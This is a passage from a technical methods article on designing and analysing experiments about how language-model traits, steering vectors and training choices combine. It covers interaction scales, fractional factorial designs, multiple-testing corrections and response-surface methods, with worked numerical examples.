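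These numbers are extreme, but they are relevant to the characters that Hahm and colleagues invented, whose second habit appeared only after both stages of training. That result is strong evidence that the combination affects behavior, but weaker evidence that the two stages interact in their effect on the model's underlying tendency, since each stage might have moved the tendency part of the way to a threshold. Researchers could test this by comparing the logits of two fixed answers, which can shift even when the habit never appears in the text. They could also use prompts that already elicit the habit some of the time.

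### Why a distance is not a trait score

Another way to measure a trait's effect is by how far it moves the output from the baseline, for example using the distance between text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). A distance has a size but no direction, so it is not a trait score.

Suppose trait A raises warmth by 10 points and trait B lowers it by 10. With both traits, warmth stays at its baseline, as expected if the effects are additive. But if we measure distance from baseline instead, the values are 10 for A, 10 for B and 0 for both, which looks like an interaction of −20.

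The same bias appears when outputs can move in many directions. If each trait shifts the output by 10 and the two shifts are at right angles, together they move it by about 14, not 20. The combined shift reaches 20 only if both shifts point the same way, and it can never be larger. Random variation increases the bias, because two samples from the same condition already differ, and the sum of two single-trait distances includes that difference twice. One experiment with prompts, covered in a later section, found sub-additive shifts in a model's recommendations. Such a result can come from measuring shifts without a sign, so that is worth checking first.

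### How often the wrong model finds an interaction

Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, used simulations to study false interactions. In one set, two factors had additive effects on the log odds of a yes-or-no outcome, but the researchers analyzed the outcomes with ordinary linear regression, which assumes that effects add in probability. They generated 10,000 datasets for each setting, with 250 to 1,000 observations per dataset. At the usual threshold, a sound test would find an interaction in about 5% of the datasets.

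When both factors had strong effects and the outcome occurred in more than 75% of cases, the linear model found too many interactions at every sample size. By symmetry, the same applies to outcomes that occur in less than 25% of cases, as many unwanted behaviors do. The problem extended to outcomes much closer to 50% in larger samples, and was milder in small samples when the effects were weaker. Logistic regression, which works in log odds, kept the error rate at about 5%.

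Collecting more data makes this problem worse, because it gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. In the example with rates of 5%, 20%, 20% and 54%, the interaction in log odds is zero, but a test on the probability scale would find a significant interaction about 40% of the time with 50 independent responses per cell and more than 90% of the time with 200.

Domingue and colleagues also derived the likely direction of the error. If β₀ is the log odds of the outcome when both factors are at their average, and β₁ and β₂ are the factors' effects in log odds, the false interaction coefficient in the linear model is roughly:

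−β₀β₁β₂ / 8

Two traits that both encourage a behavior will tend to look super-additive when the behavior is rare, because β₀ is then negative, and sub-additive when it is common.

The linear model also produced false interactions in counts and in scores with a floor. Poisson regression for counts and Tobit regression for scores with a floor brought the rate of false interactions back to about 5%. False interactions also appeared when the researchers stretched the upper part of a scale, and these were harder to fix because in practice nobody knows how much a scale is stretched. Judge scores have this problem, since a rise from 20 to 40 may not represent the same change in behavior as a rise from 60 to 80.

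Researchers can make a similar error when they fit straight lines to the effects of factors with many levels, such as steering coefficients. *Interacting With Curves* warns that if the true effects are curved, the false positive rate for interactions can reach 100% in realistic situations.

### Testing whether an interaction is removable

Noise can create a crossing or hide one, so researchers need a statistical test of whether an interaction is removable. Dunn and Anderson (2024) developed one in *The monotonic linear model*, arguing that the lack of such a test had greatly limited the use of Loftus's ideas. The model assumes that the factors' effects add on a hidden scale and that some order-preserving function, which researchers don't have to specify, converts the total into the observed score. If the cell means fit this model to within sampling error, the data are consistent with a removable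 interaction. Otherwise, the interaction is not removable. With only four cells, the test checks whether the scores cross by more than chance would explain.

A good fit means only that the traits' effects could add on some scale, and there may be no reason to use that scale.

Experiments with three levels of each factor allow a stricter test, because they can reveal a non-removable interaction even when nothing crosses. Loftus gives a made-up example, which looks like this if the factors are traits at three strengths and the scores are percentages:

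| | A off | A mild | A strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| B off | 10 | 35 | 55 |
| B mild | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| B strong | 50 | 70 | 90 |

Strengthening either trait always raises the score, but no order-preserving rescaling can make the traits' effects additive. Suppose the effects did add on some rescaled version of the score. Strong B with mild A (70) scores higher than mild B with strong A (65), and mild B alone (45) scores higher than mild A alone (35). If we add these two inequalities, the effects of mild A and mild B cancel, so strong B alone should score higher than strong A alone. But it scores lower (50 versus 55). Loftus calls this a failure of double cancellation.

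Studies of many trait pairs can also look for a pattern in the signs of the main effects and interactions. Sadowski, Dahl and colleagues (2026) studied gene-environment interactions in *The geometry of G × E*. They proved that when effects add on one scale, with equal variance throughout, and a second scale stretches or compresses the first in a consistent direction, the signs of the main effects determine the signs of the interactions on the second scale. For example, if the second scale stretches high values, any two traits that both raise the score will look super-additive.

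So if some pairs of score-raising traits are super-additive and others are sub-additive, beyond what chance would explain, a single distortion of this kind can't account for all of them. This check is less decisive for probabilities, because the curve that converts log odds to probability bends upward below 50% and downward above it, so it can produce interactions of both signs.

### Choosing a scale

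A removable interaction can still be meaningful. Rohrer and Arslan argue that the right scale can depend on the decision at hand. They imagine a company that offers mentoring to keep employees from quitting during a pandemic. Mentoring cuts the share who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The effect is larger for remote workers in log odds, but mentoring prevents about four times as many resignations per worker on site. If the company wants to keep as many people as possible now, it should count resignations. If it wants to plan for normal times, when on-site workers would be less inclined to quit, log odds may be the better guide.

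The harm from a deployed model often depends on the rate in the same way. In the example with the 54% joint rate, a company that expected 35% would see 190,000 more bad responses per million than planned, even though the effects add in log odds. Wagenmakers and colleagues accept interactions as descriptions of the observed data, and object only when researchers extend them to an underlying process. Domingue and colleagues could call their interactions false because they had simulated data that were additive in log odds, but researchers studying a real model have to argue for a scale.

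The practical argument is stronger for rates than for judge scores. If the harms are similar, a thousand extra harmful responses add the same amount of harm whatever the starting rate, but no one has shown that a ten-point increase in a sycophancy score matters equally at 20 and at 80. Claims about how traits combine inside a model also need more than a practical reason for choosing a scale.

Researchers should name the scale before they see the results, because choosing it afterwards may let them choose the sign of the interaction. They should also explain why the scale fits their question. A rate suits a question about how often users will meet a behavior, while log odds suit one about a model's preference between two fixed answers. It also helps to report the contrast on a second plausible scale, and the score in every cell so that readers can try others. Log odds are undefined at 0% and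 100%, so researchers should plan how to handle cells at those limits. If the two scales disagree, they should report this in the conclusion, for example as "super-additive in percentage points and additive in log odds". The same applies to different measures of a trait, since a training experiment described later found an interaction whose sign depended on the measure used.

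## How can many traits be tested without running every combination?

Each extra on/off trait doubles the number of cells in a full factorial design, so k traits need 2^k cells. The number of pairs of traits grows more slowly, as k(k − 1)/2. Ten traits have 45 pairs but 1,024 cells, and 848 of those cells have four or more traits switched on.

Researchers interested only in pairs could run the baseline, the ten single traits and the 45 pairs, which makes 56 cells. One study of steering vectors, described later, tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits. But each interaction contrast in this approach uses the responses from only four cells. A fractional factorial design spreads the responses over a balanced selection of cells and uses all of them in every estimate. For ten traits, a suitable selection has 128 cells. With the same total number of responses, divided equally among the cells, its interaction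 contrasts have standard errors about a quarter as large as those of the 56-cell design. Each contrast measures the interaction averaged over the settings of the other traits, instead of with those traits off. However, each estimate mixes several effects.

### Building a half fraction

In the earlier example with three traits, A and B had an interaction contrast of 15 and C added 5 points to every cell. If the researchers can run only four of the eight cells, they can choose them with a simple method from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency. They code off as −1 and on as +1, write out every combination of A and B, and multiply the two codes in each combination to get the setting of C.

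| Cell | A | B | C = AB | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C only | −1 | −1 | +1 | 15 |
| A only | +1 | −1 | −1 | 30 |
| B only | −1 | +1 | −1 | 25 |
| All three | +1 | +1 | +1 | 65 |

The average score is 40 with C on and 27.5 with C off, so C seems to add 12.5 points, but its true effect is 5. The other 7.5 points are the interaction between A and B in Yates's halved form, which is included in the estimate because C is on exactly when the product AB is +1. C and AB are aliases, which means that these four cells give only the sum of their effects.

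Multiplying columns of codes gives all the aliases. Any column multiplied by itself is a column of +1s, written I. Multiplying both sides of C = AB by C gives I = ABC, the defining relation of the design. Multiplying this by A gives A = BC, and by B gives B = AC, so every main effect in this design is aliased with a two-way interaction.

The four cells left out form an equally good half fraction, with I = −ABC. The estimate for C in that fraction is 5 − 7.5 = −2.5, so C would seem to lower the score.

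### Resolution

With more traits, researchers can choose a defining relation with more letters, which gives less troublesome aliases. If a design omits more than half of the cells, its defining relation has several terms. For example, setting D = AB and E = BC in a quarter fraction of five factors gives I = ABD = BCE = ACDE. A design's resolution is the number of letters in the shortest term, written as a Roman numeral, so this design has resolution III.

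| Resolution | Lowest-order aliases of main effects | Lowest-order aliases of two-way interactions | Fewest cells for ten traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Two-way interactions | Main effects | 16 |
| IV | Three-way interactions | Other two-way interactions | 32 |
| V | Four-way interactions | Three-way interactions | 128 |

Resolution III and IV designs can help find the few traits that matter most. Researchers need a resolution V design to measure each pair's interaction separately, which takes 16 cells for five traits and 64 for eight, according to NIST's table of standard designs.

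### A worked example with five training ingredients

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* used a resolution V half fraction. Its factors are choices of architecture and optimizer, not traits, but the arithmetic is the same. Starting from a small language model with 51 million parameters, the study switched five ingredients on or off:

- G adds a gate to the output of the attention layers.
- M replaces the usual optimizer with Muon.
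- S adds normalization steps.
- E adds mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few specialized subnetworks.
- H makes the model a hybrid by replacing six of its eight attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a kind of layer that keeps a running memory of the text.

The outcome was the loss on held-out text, a measure of prediction error in units called nats. Lower is better.

Of the 32 possible configurations, the study ran the 16 in which the five codes multiply to +1, so the defining relation is I = GMSEH. These are the five configurations with one ingredient, the ten with three and the one with all five. Multiplying the relation by G gives G = MSEH, and multiplying it by GM gives GM = SEH. Each main effect is therefore aliased with a four-way interaction, and each two-way interaction with a three-way interaction. The study trained every configuration with two seeds, which changed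 the initial weights and the training data. Each contrast below is the difference between two averages of eight configurations.

| Effect | Alias | Mean | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | GMSH | −0.0983 | −0.0964 | −0.1001 |
| M | GSEH | −0.0506 | −0.0486 | −0.0526 |
| H | GMSE | −0.0365 | −0.0369 | −0.0361 |
| S | GMEH | −0.0194 | −0.0190 | −0.0198 |
| G | MSEH | +0.0018 | +0.0021 | +0.0015 |
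| MH | GSE | +0.0122 | +0.0106 | +0.0139 |
| GM | SEH | +0.0116 | +0.0108 | +0.0124 |
| SE | GMH | −0.0111 | −0.0124 | −0.0099 |
| ME | GSH | −0.0092 | −0.0094 | −0.0090 |
| GE | MSH | −0.0068 | −0.0073 | −0.0063 |
| GS | MEH | −0.0052 | −0.0063 | −0.0041 |
| SH | GME | +0.0030 | +0.0027 | +0.0033 |
| GH | MSE | +0.0012 | +0.0042 | −0.0018 |
| MS | GEH | −0.0004 | +0.0014 | −0.0021 |
| EH | GMS | +0.0003 | +0.0012 | −0.0005 |

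The largest two-way contrast, between Muon and the hybrid, is +0.0122 nats. This is the average loss with both or neither, minus the average loss with exactly one, again in Yates's halved form. If we assume that the contrast's alias, GSE, is zero, Muon lowers the loss by 0.0506 + 0.0122 = 0.0628 nats without the hybrid and by 0.0506 − 0.0122 = 0.0384 nats with it. The hybrid therefore reduces Muon's benefit by 0.0244 nats, twice the contrast, and Muon reduces the hybrid's benefit by the same amount.

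The study concludes that the large gains mostly combine, and notes that this contrast stays below a practical bound of 0.02 nats even with a margin of error added. But the full change in benefit is 0.024 nats, which exceeds both that bound and the main effect of extra normalization. Muon is still worth adding with or without the hybrid.

### Estimating noise without repeated runs

With one seed, the study had 16 losses from which to estimate 16 quantities (the overall mean and 15 contrasts), so it had no data left to measure noise. Lenth (1989), in *Quick and Easy Analysis of Unreplicated Factorials*, proposed a way around this, which estimates the noise from the contrasts themselves on the assumption that most true effects are zero. For the first seed, the calculation goes as follows:

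1. Ignore the signs and take the median of the 15 contrasts, which is 0.0094.
2. Multiply it by 1.5 to get 0.0141. If the contrasts were pure noise with a normal distribution, this would be close to their standard error.
3. Discard any contrast more than 2.5 times as large as this (above 0.0353), since it is probably a real effect. This removes E, M and H.
4. Take the median of the other 12 contrasts, 0.0068, and multiply it by 1.5 to get 0.0102, the pseudo-standard error.

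In a 16-run design, the standard error of a contrast is half the standard deviation of a single run, so this result implies a standard deviation of about 0.020 nats between repeated runs. When the study repeated the runs, the standard deviation was only 0.0036 nats. Lenth's method had overstated the noise about sixfold because many of the 12 remaining contrasts were small real effects. The two-way contrasts from the two seeds had a correlation of 0.94, which pure noise would not produce. Only E, M and H clearly differed from zero by Lenth's estimate, but S and six of the ten two-way contrasts also did when the noise was estimated from the repeats.

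Lenth's method assumes that most effects are zero, which is doubtful for language model traits because spillover between them is common. With only one model trained per cell, the method is likely to miss modest interactions, and a second training seed is a better use of money than a more elaborate analysis. However, a second seed can't separate a two-way effect from a three-way effect aliased with it, because either one would appear under both seeds.

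### The same design with five traits

Suppose the factors are prompts for warmth (W), deference (D), confidence (C), brevity (B) and playfulness (P), and the outcome is a sycophancy score. The half fraction defined by I = WDCBP has 16 cells, which are the five single traits, the ten combinations of three traits, and all five traits together. To estimate the interaction between warmth and deference, researchers average the eight cells with both traits or neither, subtract the average of the eight cells with exactly one, and double the result. To observe the baseline and all ten pairs directly, they can instead run the other half, which also includes the five combinations of four traits.

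The aliases can mislead researchers. Suppose warmth and deference do nothing, but confidence, brevity and playfulness add 40 points only when all three are on. Two of the 16 cells contain all three traits, one with warmth and deference both off and the other with both on. Both cells fall in the "both or neither" group, so they raise its average by 10 points. After doubling, the researchers would report a 20-point interaction between warmth and deference, even though neither trait has any effect.

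### Are high-order interactions small?

Researchers usually justify running only a fraction of the combinations by the effect hierarchy principle, which Chen (2026), in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, describes as the assumption that the aliased interactions are negligible. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives a reason to expect this. If the outcome changes smoothly and the factors vary over a small range, a flat surface fits well and a slightly curved one fits better. Higher-order interactions correspond to finer details of the surface, which tend to matter less. Rocke's example is a chemical reactor tested in all 32 combinations of five factors. Three main effects and two two-way interactions were large, and 16 of the runs would have been enough to find these five effects.

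Trait experiments may not meet these conditions. Turning on a persona prompt is a large change, and many cells in a fraction have several traits on, which pushes scores towards the ceiling. Suppose a model scores 20 at baseline and each of three traits adds 30 points, up to a maximum of 100. Any two traits together score 80, as predicted, but all three score 100 instead of 110. The two-way contrasts with the third trait off are zero, but the three-way contrast is −10. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that openness was near the ceiling before any steering in the models they tested.

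One factor can also override others. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, for example, a character description in the prompt removed the effect of a steering vector. If a description removed the effects of two steering vectors, it would also remove any interaction between them. The three-way interaction would then be as large as the two-way interaction between the vectors, averaged over prompts with and without the description.

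The evidence is mixed on whether interactions above two-way are small enough to ignore in language models. In the coding experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, the three-way interactions calculated earlier were about one percentage point or less. The five-ingredient study also trained the baseline configuration, which is outside the fraction, with the first seed. If there were no interactions above two-way, the contrasts for that seed would predict that adding the gate to the baseline raises the loss by about 0.001 nats, but it lowered the loss by 0.019. The gap is about four times what noise between runs would typically produce, so some higher-order interactions are probably real. The gap combines 16 of these interactions, so each could be small, but the smaller two-way contrasts in the table are hard to attribute with confidence.

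### Separating aliases with follow-up runs

Researchers who find a large contrast can run more cells to find out which alias is responsible. One way is a fold-over, which repeats the design with every setting reversed. Rocke describes its use at a chemical plant where a filtration step took twice as long as at older plants. Engineers tested seven possible causes in eight runs, a resolution III design. Changing the temperature seemed to save about 17 minutes, but this estimate was aliased with the interaction between the water supply and the rate of adding caustic soda. Eight reversed runs flipped the sign of the interaction in the estimate but not the sign of the main effect, so the engineers could separate the two. Over all 16 runs, temperature made a difference of less than half a minute, and the interaction accounted for about 16 minutes. The interaction was still aliased with two other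 two-way interactions, but Rocke considers it the likely cause because the water supply and the caustic soda also had large main effects.

For a half fraction of five traits, the fold-over is the other half, and together they make the full design. If researchers suspect a specific interaction, testing one more combination can be enough. In the sycophancy example, they could turn on confidence, brevity, playfulness and warmth, but not deference. If the extra 40 points still appear, the combination of warmth and deference did not cause them.

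Chen shows that running the halves in separate, planned stages is equivalent to running the full design at once, as long as the outcomes do not depend on the stage. An update to a hosted model between stages would break this condition, so researchers should repeat a few of the original cells in the second stage. Chen also warns against choosing the analysis based on a test of whether the aliased effects are zero, because the final 95% confidence intervals may then contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

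It is therefore better to decide in advance how to handle aliases. Walwyn and colleagues describe a trial that did this when testing six changes to the feedback given to 638 clinical and audit staff. The trial used 32 of the 64 combinations. Because each three-way interaction was aliased with another, the analysis plan specified which half to include. Chavarro Polania (2026), in *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, was more cautious, using a 16-run half fraction of five training settings only for main effects and studying interactions in separate runs.

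### When a standard fraction doesn't fit

A fraction saves money only if the cells are expensive. Chen found that putting a fixed number of observations into fewer cells does not by itself make the estimates more precise. For traits set by prompts or steering, the expense depends mainly on the number of responses, so researchers can run all 32 cells of a five-trait experiment with half as many responses per cell as in a 16-cell fraction, and avoid aliasing. Even 1,024 cells may be practical with ten responses per cell. Fractions are most valuable when every cell needs its own training run. Separately trained adapters fall in between, because each one needs training but researchers can then add them together in any combination without further training.

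A prompt with many traits may also become too long. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) presents designs in which every prompt contains the same number of components, and each component and each pair appears about equally often. With ten traits, three per prompt and 30 prompts, each trait would appear nine times and each pair twice. This design could help find the strongest traits, but 30 prompts are too few to estimate all 45 pairwise interactions.

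Factors with several levels need many more cells. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) studied systems that search documents before a language model answers. Their eight factors had two to five levels each, giving 30,720 combinations. They used a D-optimal design, in which an algorithm picks the cells that make the estimated coefficients as precise as possible overall. Estimating the main effects and all 28 two-way interactions required 232 coefficients, and they planned 242 runs. After they dropped one unpromising method and some runs timed out, only 167 runs remained. These were too few to estimate all the coefficients, so they compared the gain from a combined system with the sum of the gains from its separate techniques. Three techniques whose separate gains summed to 47% improved retrieval by only 17% together. This is good evidence that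 the gains do not add, but it doesn't show which pair of techniques is responsible.

### Correcting for many tests

Testing 45 pairs at the 5% level gives an average of two or three false positives even if no pair interacts, and about a 90% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each pair would need a p-value below 0.0011. The Šidák correction is slightly less strict but assumes independent tests. The five-ingredient study used the Šidák correction for its 15 contrasts, which raised the margin of error from about 2.1 standard errors to 3.4 (0.0043 nats).

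The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient, because it limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. Researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. They accept the largest p-value that passes and all smaller ones. Chavarro Polania used this method for the five main effects. After five minutes of training, the effect of the learning rate had the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.023, which was below its threshold of 0.05 × 4/5 = 0.04 but above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.01.

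Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screen that produces a list of pairs to retest, while Bonferroni is safer for claiming that a particular pair interacts. Either way, researchers should count every test they run. If they score all ten traits in every cell, 45 pairs become 450 tests. They should also retest the largest interactions on new prompts, since the largest of many noisy estimates is usually an overestimate.

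## How is the joint effect of trait strengths mapped?

An experiment with each trait on or off covers only the ends of each trait's range of strengths. A steering coefficient can take any value, and the effects of two traits might add at low strengths but interact at high ones.

Researchers need at least three levels of a factor to measure curvature in its effect, because many curves can pass through the same two points. Suppose a model scores 34 for some behavior without steering and 34 again with a steering coefficient of 2. An experiment with only those two levels would show no effect, but the score might have risen to 38 at a coefficient of 1.

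Curvature can be checked by adding just one cell to a two-by-two experiment, a center point with both traits at medium strength. If neither trait's effect is curved, the center point's score should equal the average of the four corners. A difference is evidence of curvature but, as NIST explains, one center point isn't enough to identify which trait is responsible. If the two effects curve in opposite directions, they could also cancel and leave no difference.

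### The response surface method

The standard way to map curved effects came from the chemical industry. When the statistician George Box joined the British company ICI in 1948, its chemists told him they had tried factorial experiments without success. According to Box (1999), in *Statistics as a Catalyst to Learning by Scientific Method Part II*, the chemists had planned enormous experiments in advance, and the first few results showed they had chosen the wrong ranges and some of the wrong factors. Box and the chemist K. B. Wilson proposed working in small steps instead, in a 1951 paper reprinted as Box and Wilson (1992), *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions*.

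Response surface methodology treats the outcome as an unknown smooth function of the factors and approximates it over a limited region with a simple polynomial. Experimenters start with a two-level design, then change the factors in the direction that improves the outcome fastest. Near the peak, the linear effects shrink and curvature matters more, so they test more combinations of factor settings and add squared terms to the model. Box reports an example in which the flight time of paper helicopters rose from 2.23 to 3.47 seconds over the first 21 runs.

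For two factors, the second-order model is:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₁x₁² + β₂₂x₂² + β₁₂x₁x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the two traits. The squared terms let each trait's effect follow a curve, and the cross term β₁₂x₁x₂ lets the effect of one trait depend on the strength of the other. A model with k traits has one constant, k linear terms, k squared terms and k(k − 1)/2 cross terms, which gives 6 coefficients for two traits, 10 for three and 15 for four.

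### A worked surface

Suppose researchers steer a model with two vectors, each with a coefficient between 0 and 2. They code the strengths so that −1 means off, 0 means a coefficient of 1 and +1 means a coefficient of 2. The fitted surface for some trait score is:

y = 50 + 6x₁ + 4x₂ − 6x₁² − 4x₂² + 4x₁x₂

The equation gives these scores:

| | Trait 1 off (−1) | Trait 1 medium (0) | Trait 1 full (+1) |
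|---|---|---|---|
| Trait 2 off (−1) | 34 | 42 | 38 |
| Trait 2 medium (0) | 38 | 50 | 50 |
| Trait 2 full (+1) | 34 | 50 | 54 |

The four corners average 40 and the center scores 50, so the surface is curved. If the researchers had tested only the corners, they would have concluded that trait 2 has no effect without trait 1, because the score there is 34 at both the lowest and highest strengths of trait 2.

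The interaction contrast from the corners is 54 − 38 − 34 + 34 = 16. With both traits at medium instead of full strength, it is 50 − 42 − 38 + 34 = 4. In a second-order model, the contrast equals β₁₂ times the change in x₁ times the change in x₂, so doubling both strengths quadruples it. A reported interaction is therefore hard to interpret without the strengths at which it was measured.

At the peak, the surface is level in both directions. Setting both slopes to zero gives two equations:

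6 − 12x₁ + 4x₂ = 0

4 + 4x₁ − 8x₂ = 0

The solution is x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.9 (coefficients of 1.8 and 1.9), where the score is 54.2. Without the cross term, the solution would be (0.5, 0.5). Researchers who tuned each vector with the other switched off would do worse still, choosing x₁ = 0.17 and x₂ = 0 for a combined score of 50.8.

A level point could also be a minimum or a saddle, which rises in some directions and falls in others. To find out which, we put the second-order coefficients in a matrix, with the squared terms on the diagonal and half the cross term in the other two places:

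| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −6 | 2 |
| x₂ | 2 | −4 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix give the curvature along the surface's two natural axes. They are −5 ± √5, or about −2.8 and −7.2. Both are negative, so the score falls in every direction and the point is a maximum. The score falls more slowly along the axis that strengthens or weakens both traits together. If the cross term were larger than about 9.8, one eigenvalue would be positive and the point would be a saddle. Box calls this step canonical analysis. He recommends a few extra runs to check any interesting feature of a fitted surface, which here would mean testing the model at coefficients of 1.8 and 1.9.

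### Choosing the cells

The obvious design is a full grid with three levels of each factor, but it grows quickly. Two other designs, the central composite and the Box–Behnken, need fewer cells for three or more factors. NIST gives these run counts, which include repeated runs at the center for the last two designs:

| Design | Two factors | Three factors |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients to estimate | 6 | 10 |
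| Full three-level grid | 9 | 27 |
| Central composite | 13 | 20 |
| Box–Behnken | None | 15 |

A central composite design consists of the corners of a two-level factorial, several runs at the center, and two "star points" per factor, with that factor at an extreme and the others at medium strength. Researchers who have already run the factorial can keep those results and add the remaining runs. If they worry that conditions have changed between the two stages, they can use a 14-run version for two factors, with three center runs in each stage, so that a uniform shift between stages doesn't bias the other coefficients.

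In the original version, the star points lie beyond the corners, at ±1.41 for two factors and ±1.68 for three. This makes the design rotatable, meaning the precision of a prediction depends only on its distance from the center. But with steering, −1.41 would be a coefficient of −0.41, which pushes the model away from the trait. Shrinking the design to fit between off and full strength would keep the cells with one trait off and the other at medium strength, but it would lose the original corners, including the baseline. The face-centered version avoids both problems by placing the star points at ±1, but it estimates the squared terms less precisely. For two traits, it has the same nine cells as the full grid.

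A Box–Behnken design for three factors has 12 cells with two factors at their extremes and the third at medium strength, plus three center runs. Penn State's *Box-Behnken Designs* recommends it when the corners are too extreme. This is a concern with steering, since three vectors at full strength may produce gibberish. However, the design also omits the baseline, where every trait is off, and the three corners where only one trait is on. Researchers using it should add at least the baseline. Otherwise, their estimate of how two traits interact when the third is off depends entirely on the fitted model.

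Researchers repeat the center point mainly to measure noise. If each cell is a separate training run, the repeats need different training seeds. If the cells differ only in steering coefficients, researchers can measure the noise in every cell from its many responses and use the runs they would have spent on repeats to test more strengths.

### How single traits respond to strength

Whether a second-order surface fits depends first on how each trait responds when steered alone. Over a modest range, the response is often close to a straight line. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.1 8B was steered toward five moral concerns, a line explained at least 90% of the variation in every case. Care had the steepest slope, while authority and loyalty were nearly flat under ordinary steering vectors.

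*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026), a separate study from the similarly titled one by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, tested ten evenly spaced coefficients for each of the Big Five. The target trait's score changed almost linearly with the coefficient, and the text stayed mostly fluent. But the highest coefficient tested was the one the study had estimated to be best, so the results don't show what happens at higher coefficients. The scores of the other four traits followed much less regular curves. A straight line may therefore fit a vector's effect on its own trait better than its effects on the other traits.

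Over a wider range of steering strengths, trait scores typically follow an inverted U. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors with coefficients from 1 to 20. Trait scores generally peaked at low to moderate coefficients, while coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. A minority of behaviors, mostly formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering.

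The location of the peak also depends on the vector. For a "vegan" persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors computed from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while those computed from more examples still worked at higher ones. A coefficient of 5 does not produce the same trait strength with every vector, so researchers who recompute a vector need to measure its curve again.

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for the inverted U. They gave two models pairs of fixed answers, one expressing a concept and one expressing its opposite, and measured two quantities as they changed the strength of an intervention. "Preference" is the log odds of the first answer against the second. "Utility" is the log odds that the model produces either of the two answers instead of some other text. Preference rose roughly linearly and then leveled off, while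 utility was highest near zero and fell as the intervention grew stronger in either direction. The probability of producing the first answer is the product of the two corresponding probabilities, so it can rise while preference grows and fall once utility drops sharply. This measure of utility is narrow because it counts a good answer in different words as a failure.

They fitted preference with the following curve, where α is the steering coefficient:

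preference = (sα + c) × D(α) + b

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

The first factor is a straight line with slope s. D is a "validity" factor that shrinks as steering pushes the activations away from the region the model learned to handle in training. D is highest at strength α₀, and L and p set how quickly it shrinks. These three constants can differ between positive and negative steering, which gives nine adjustable numbers in all.

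The curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings, for steering vectors, LoRA adapters and direct changes to the weights alike, but they have so many adjustable numbers that this close fit supports the theory less than it might seem to. A harder test is to fit a curve to one set of questions and use it to predict the results on another. For preference under steering vectors, average R² on new questions ranged from 0.53 to 0.88 across methods and models (1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the mean). For direct weight changes, it fell as low as −3.79. When Xu and colleagues refitted the same formula to the new questions, it usually fitted well. The general shape of the curves therefore seems to carry over better than the exact numbers, though one of the test sets had only eight questions per concept.

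### When a quadratic doesn't fit

A quadratic curve falls away from its peak at the same rate on both sides, so it can't represent a plateau or a sudden collapse. Yap found three response shapes in the tool-using agent described earlier. The effects of the autonomy and deference vectors grew steadily and then dropped suddenly. The vector for eagerness to use tools made performance worse at intermediate strengths, but at high strengths the agent settled into a new, stable pattern of behavior. The other two vectors only suppressed the agent's usual behavior. A joint experiment should set the range of each factor separately, because the autonomy vector still worked at a strength of 3, where the deference vector caused a collapse.

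Comparing only the ends of a range can also mislead. Zeng and colleagues judged a trait's steerability partly by how much its score changed between coefficients of 0 and 2.5, which misses any peak in between. They tested pairs of traits only with both vectors at maximum strength, one corner of the response surface.

A joint experiment from outside language models shows how badly a quadratic can fail. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained simple agents to reach goals in small grid worlds and altered their rewards to produce behavior resembling psychological disorders. The "mania" setting encouraged agents to stay near danger, and the "impulsivity" setting made future rewards count for less. These are the death rates when both varied:

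| | No mania | Mania 0.1 | Mania 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No impulsivity | 0% | 70% | 82% |
| Impulsivity 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Impulsivity 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the highest mania dose, the additive model predicts an 82% death rate with either dose of impulsivity, but the observed rate is zero. Prasad's explanation is that dying in lava takes several committed steps, which an agent that cares little about the future won't take. If we treat the doses as evenly spaced and fit a second-order surface, the estimated death rate with mild impulsivity and no mania is an impossible −17%, so the raw grid is more informative. The grid also shows where to test next, because the effect of mania disappears somewhere between impulsivity doses of 0 and 0.2.

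Prasad's other grid, which combined "anxiety" and "depression", is less convincing. The outcome fell from 0.50 to zero at the strongest dose of either trait alone. Adding the two effects predicts −0.50 for the combination, but the outcome can't go below zero. That floor alone would produce a departure from additivity of 0.50, which is the largest the study reports for this pair.

Researchers can check a quadratic model by comparing each cell's observed mean with its fitted mean. A three-by-three grid has nine cells and the model has six coefficients, which leaves only three degrees of freedom for this test, so extra strengths are useful. If the fit is poor, researchers can narrow the range to exclude an abrupt change in the score, transform the score, or run a finer grid. Seven strengths of each vector make 49 cells, which is practical when no cell needs its own training run. If the grid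 includes the cells where each trait is off, researchers can calculate an interaction contrast at every combination of strengths without fitting a model.

A flexible model can then smooth out the noise. A spline joins short curved pieces, while a Gaussian process estimates the score at an untested combination from the results at nearby ones and gives a margin of error. Both can fit a surface with more than one peak, but they can locate a sudden change only if enough combinations near it were tested.

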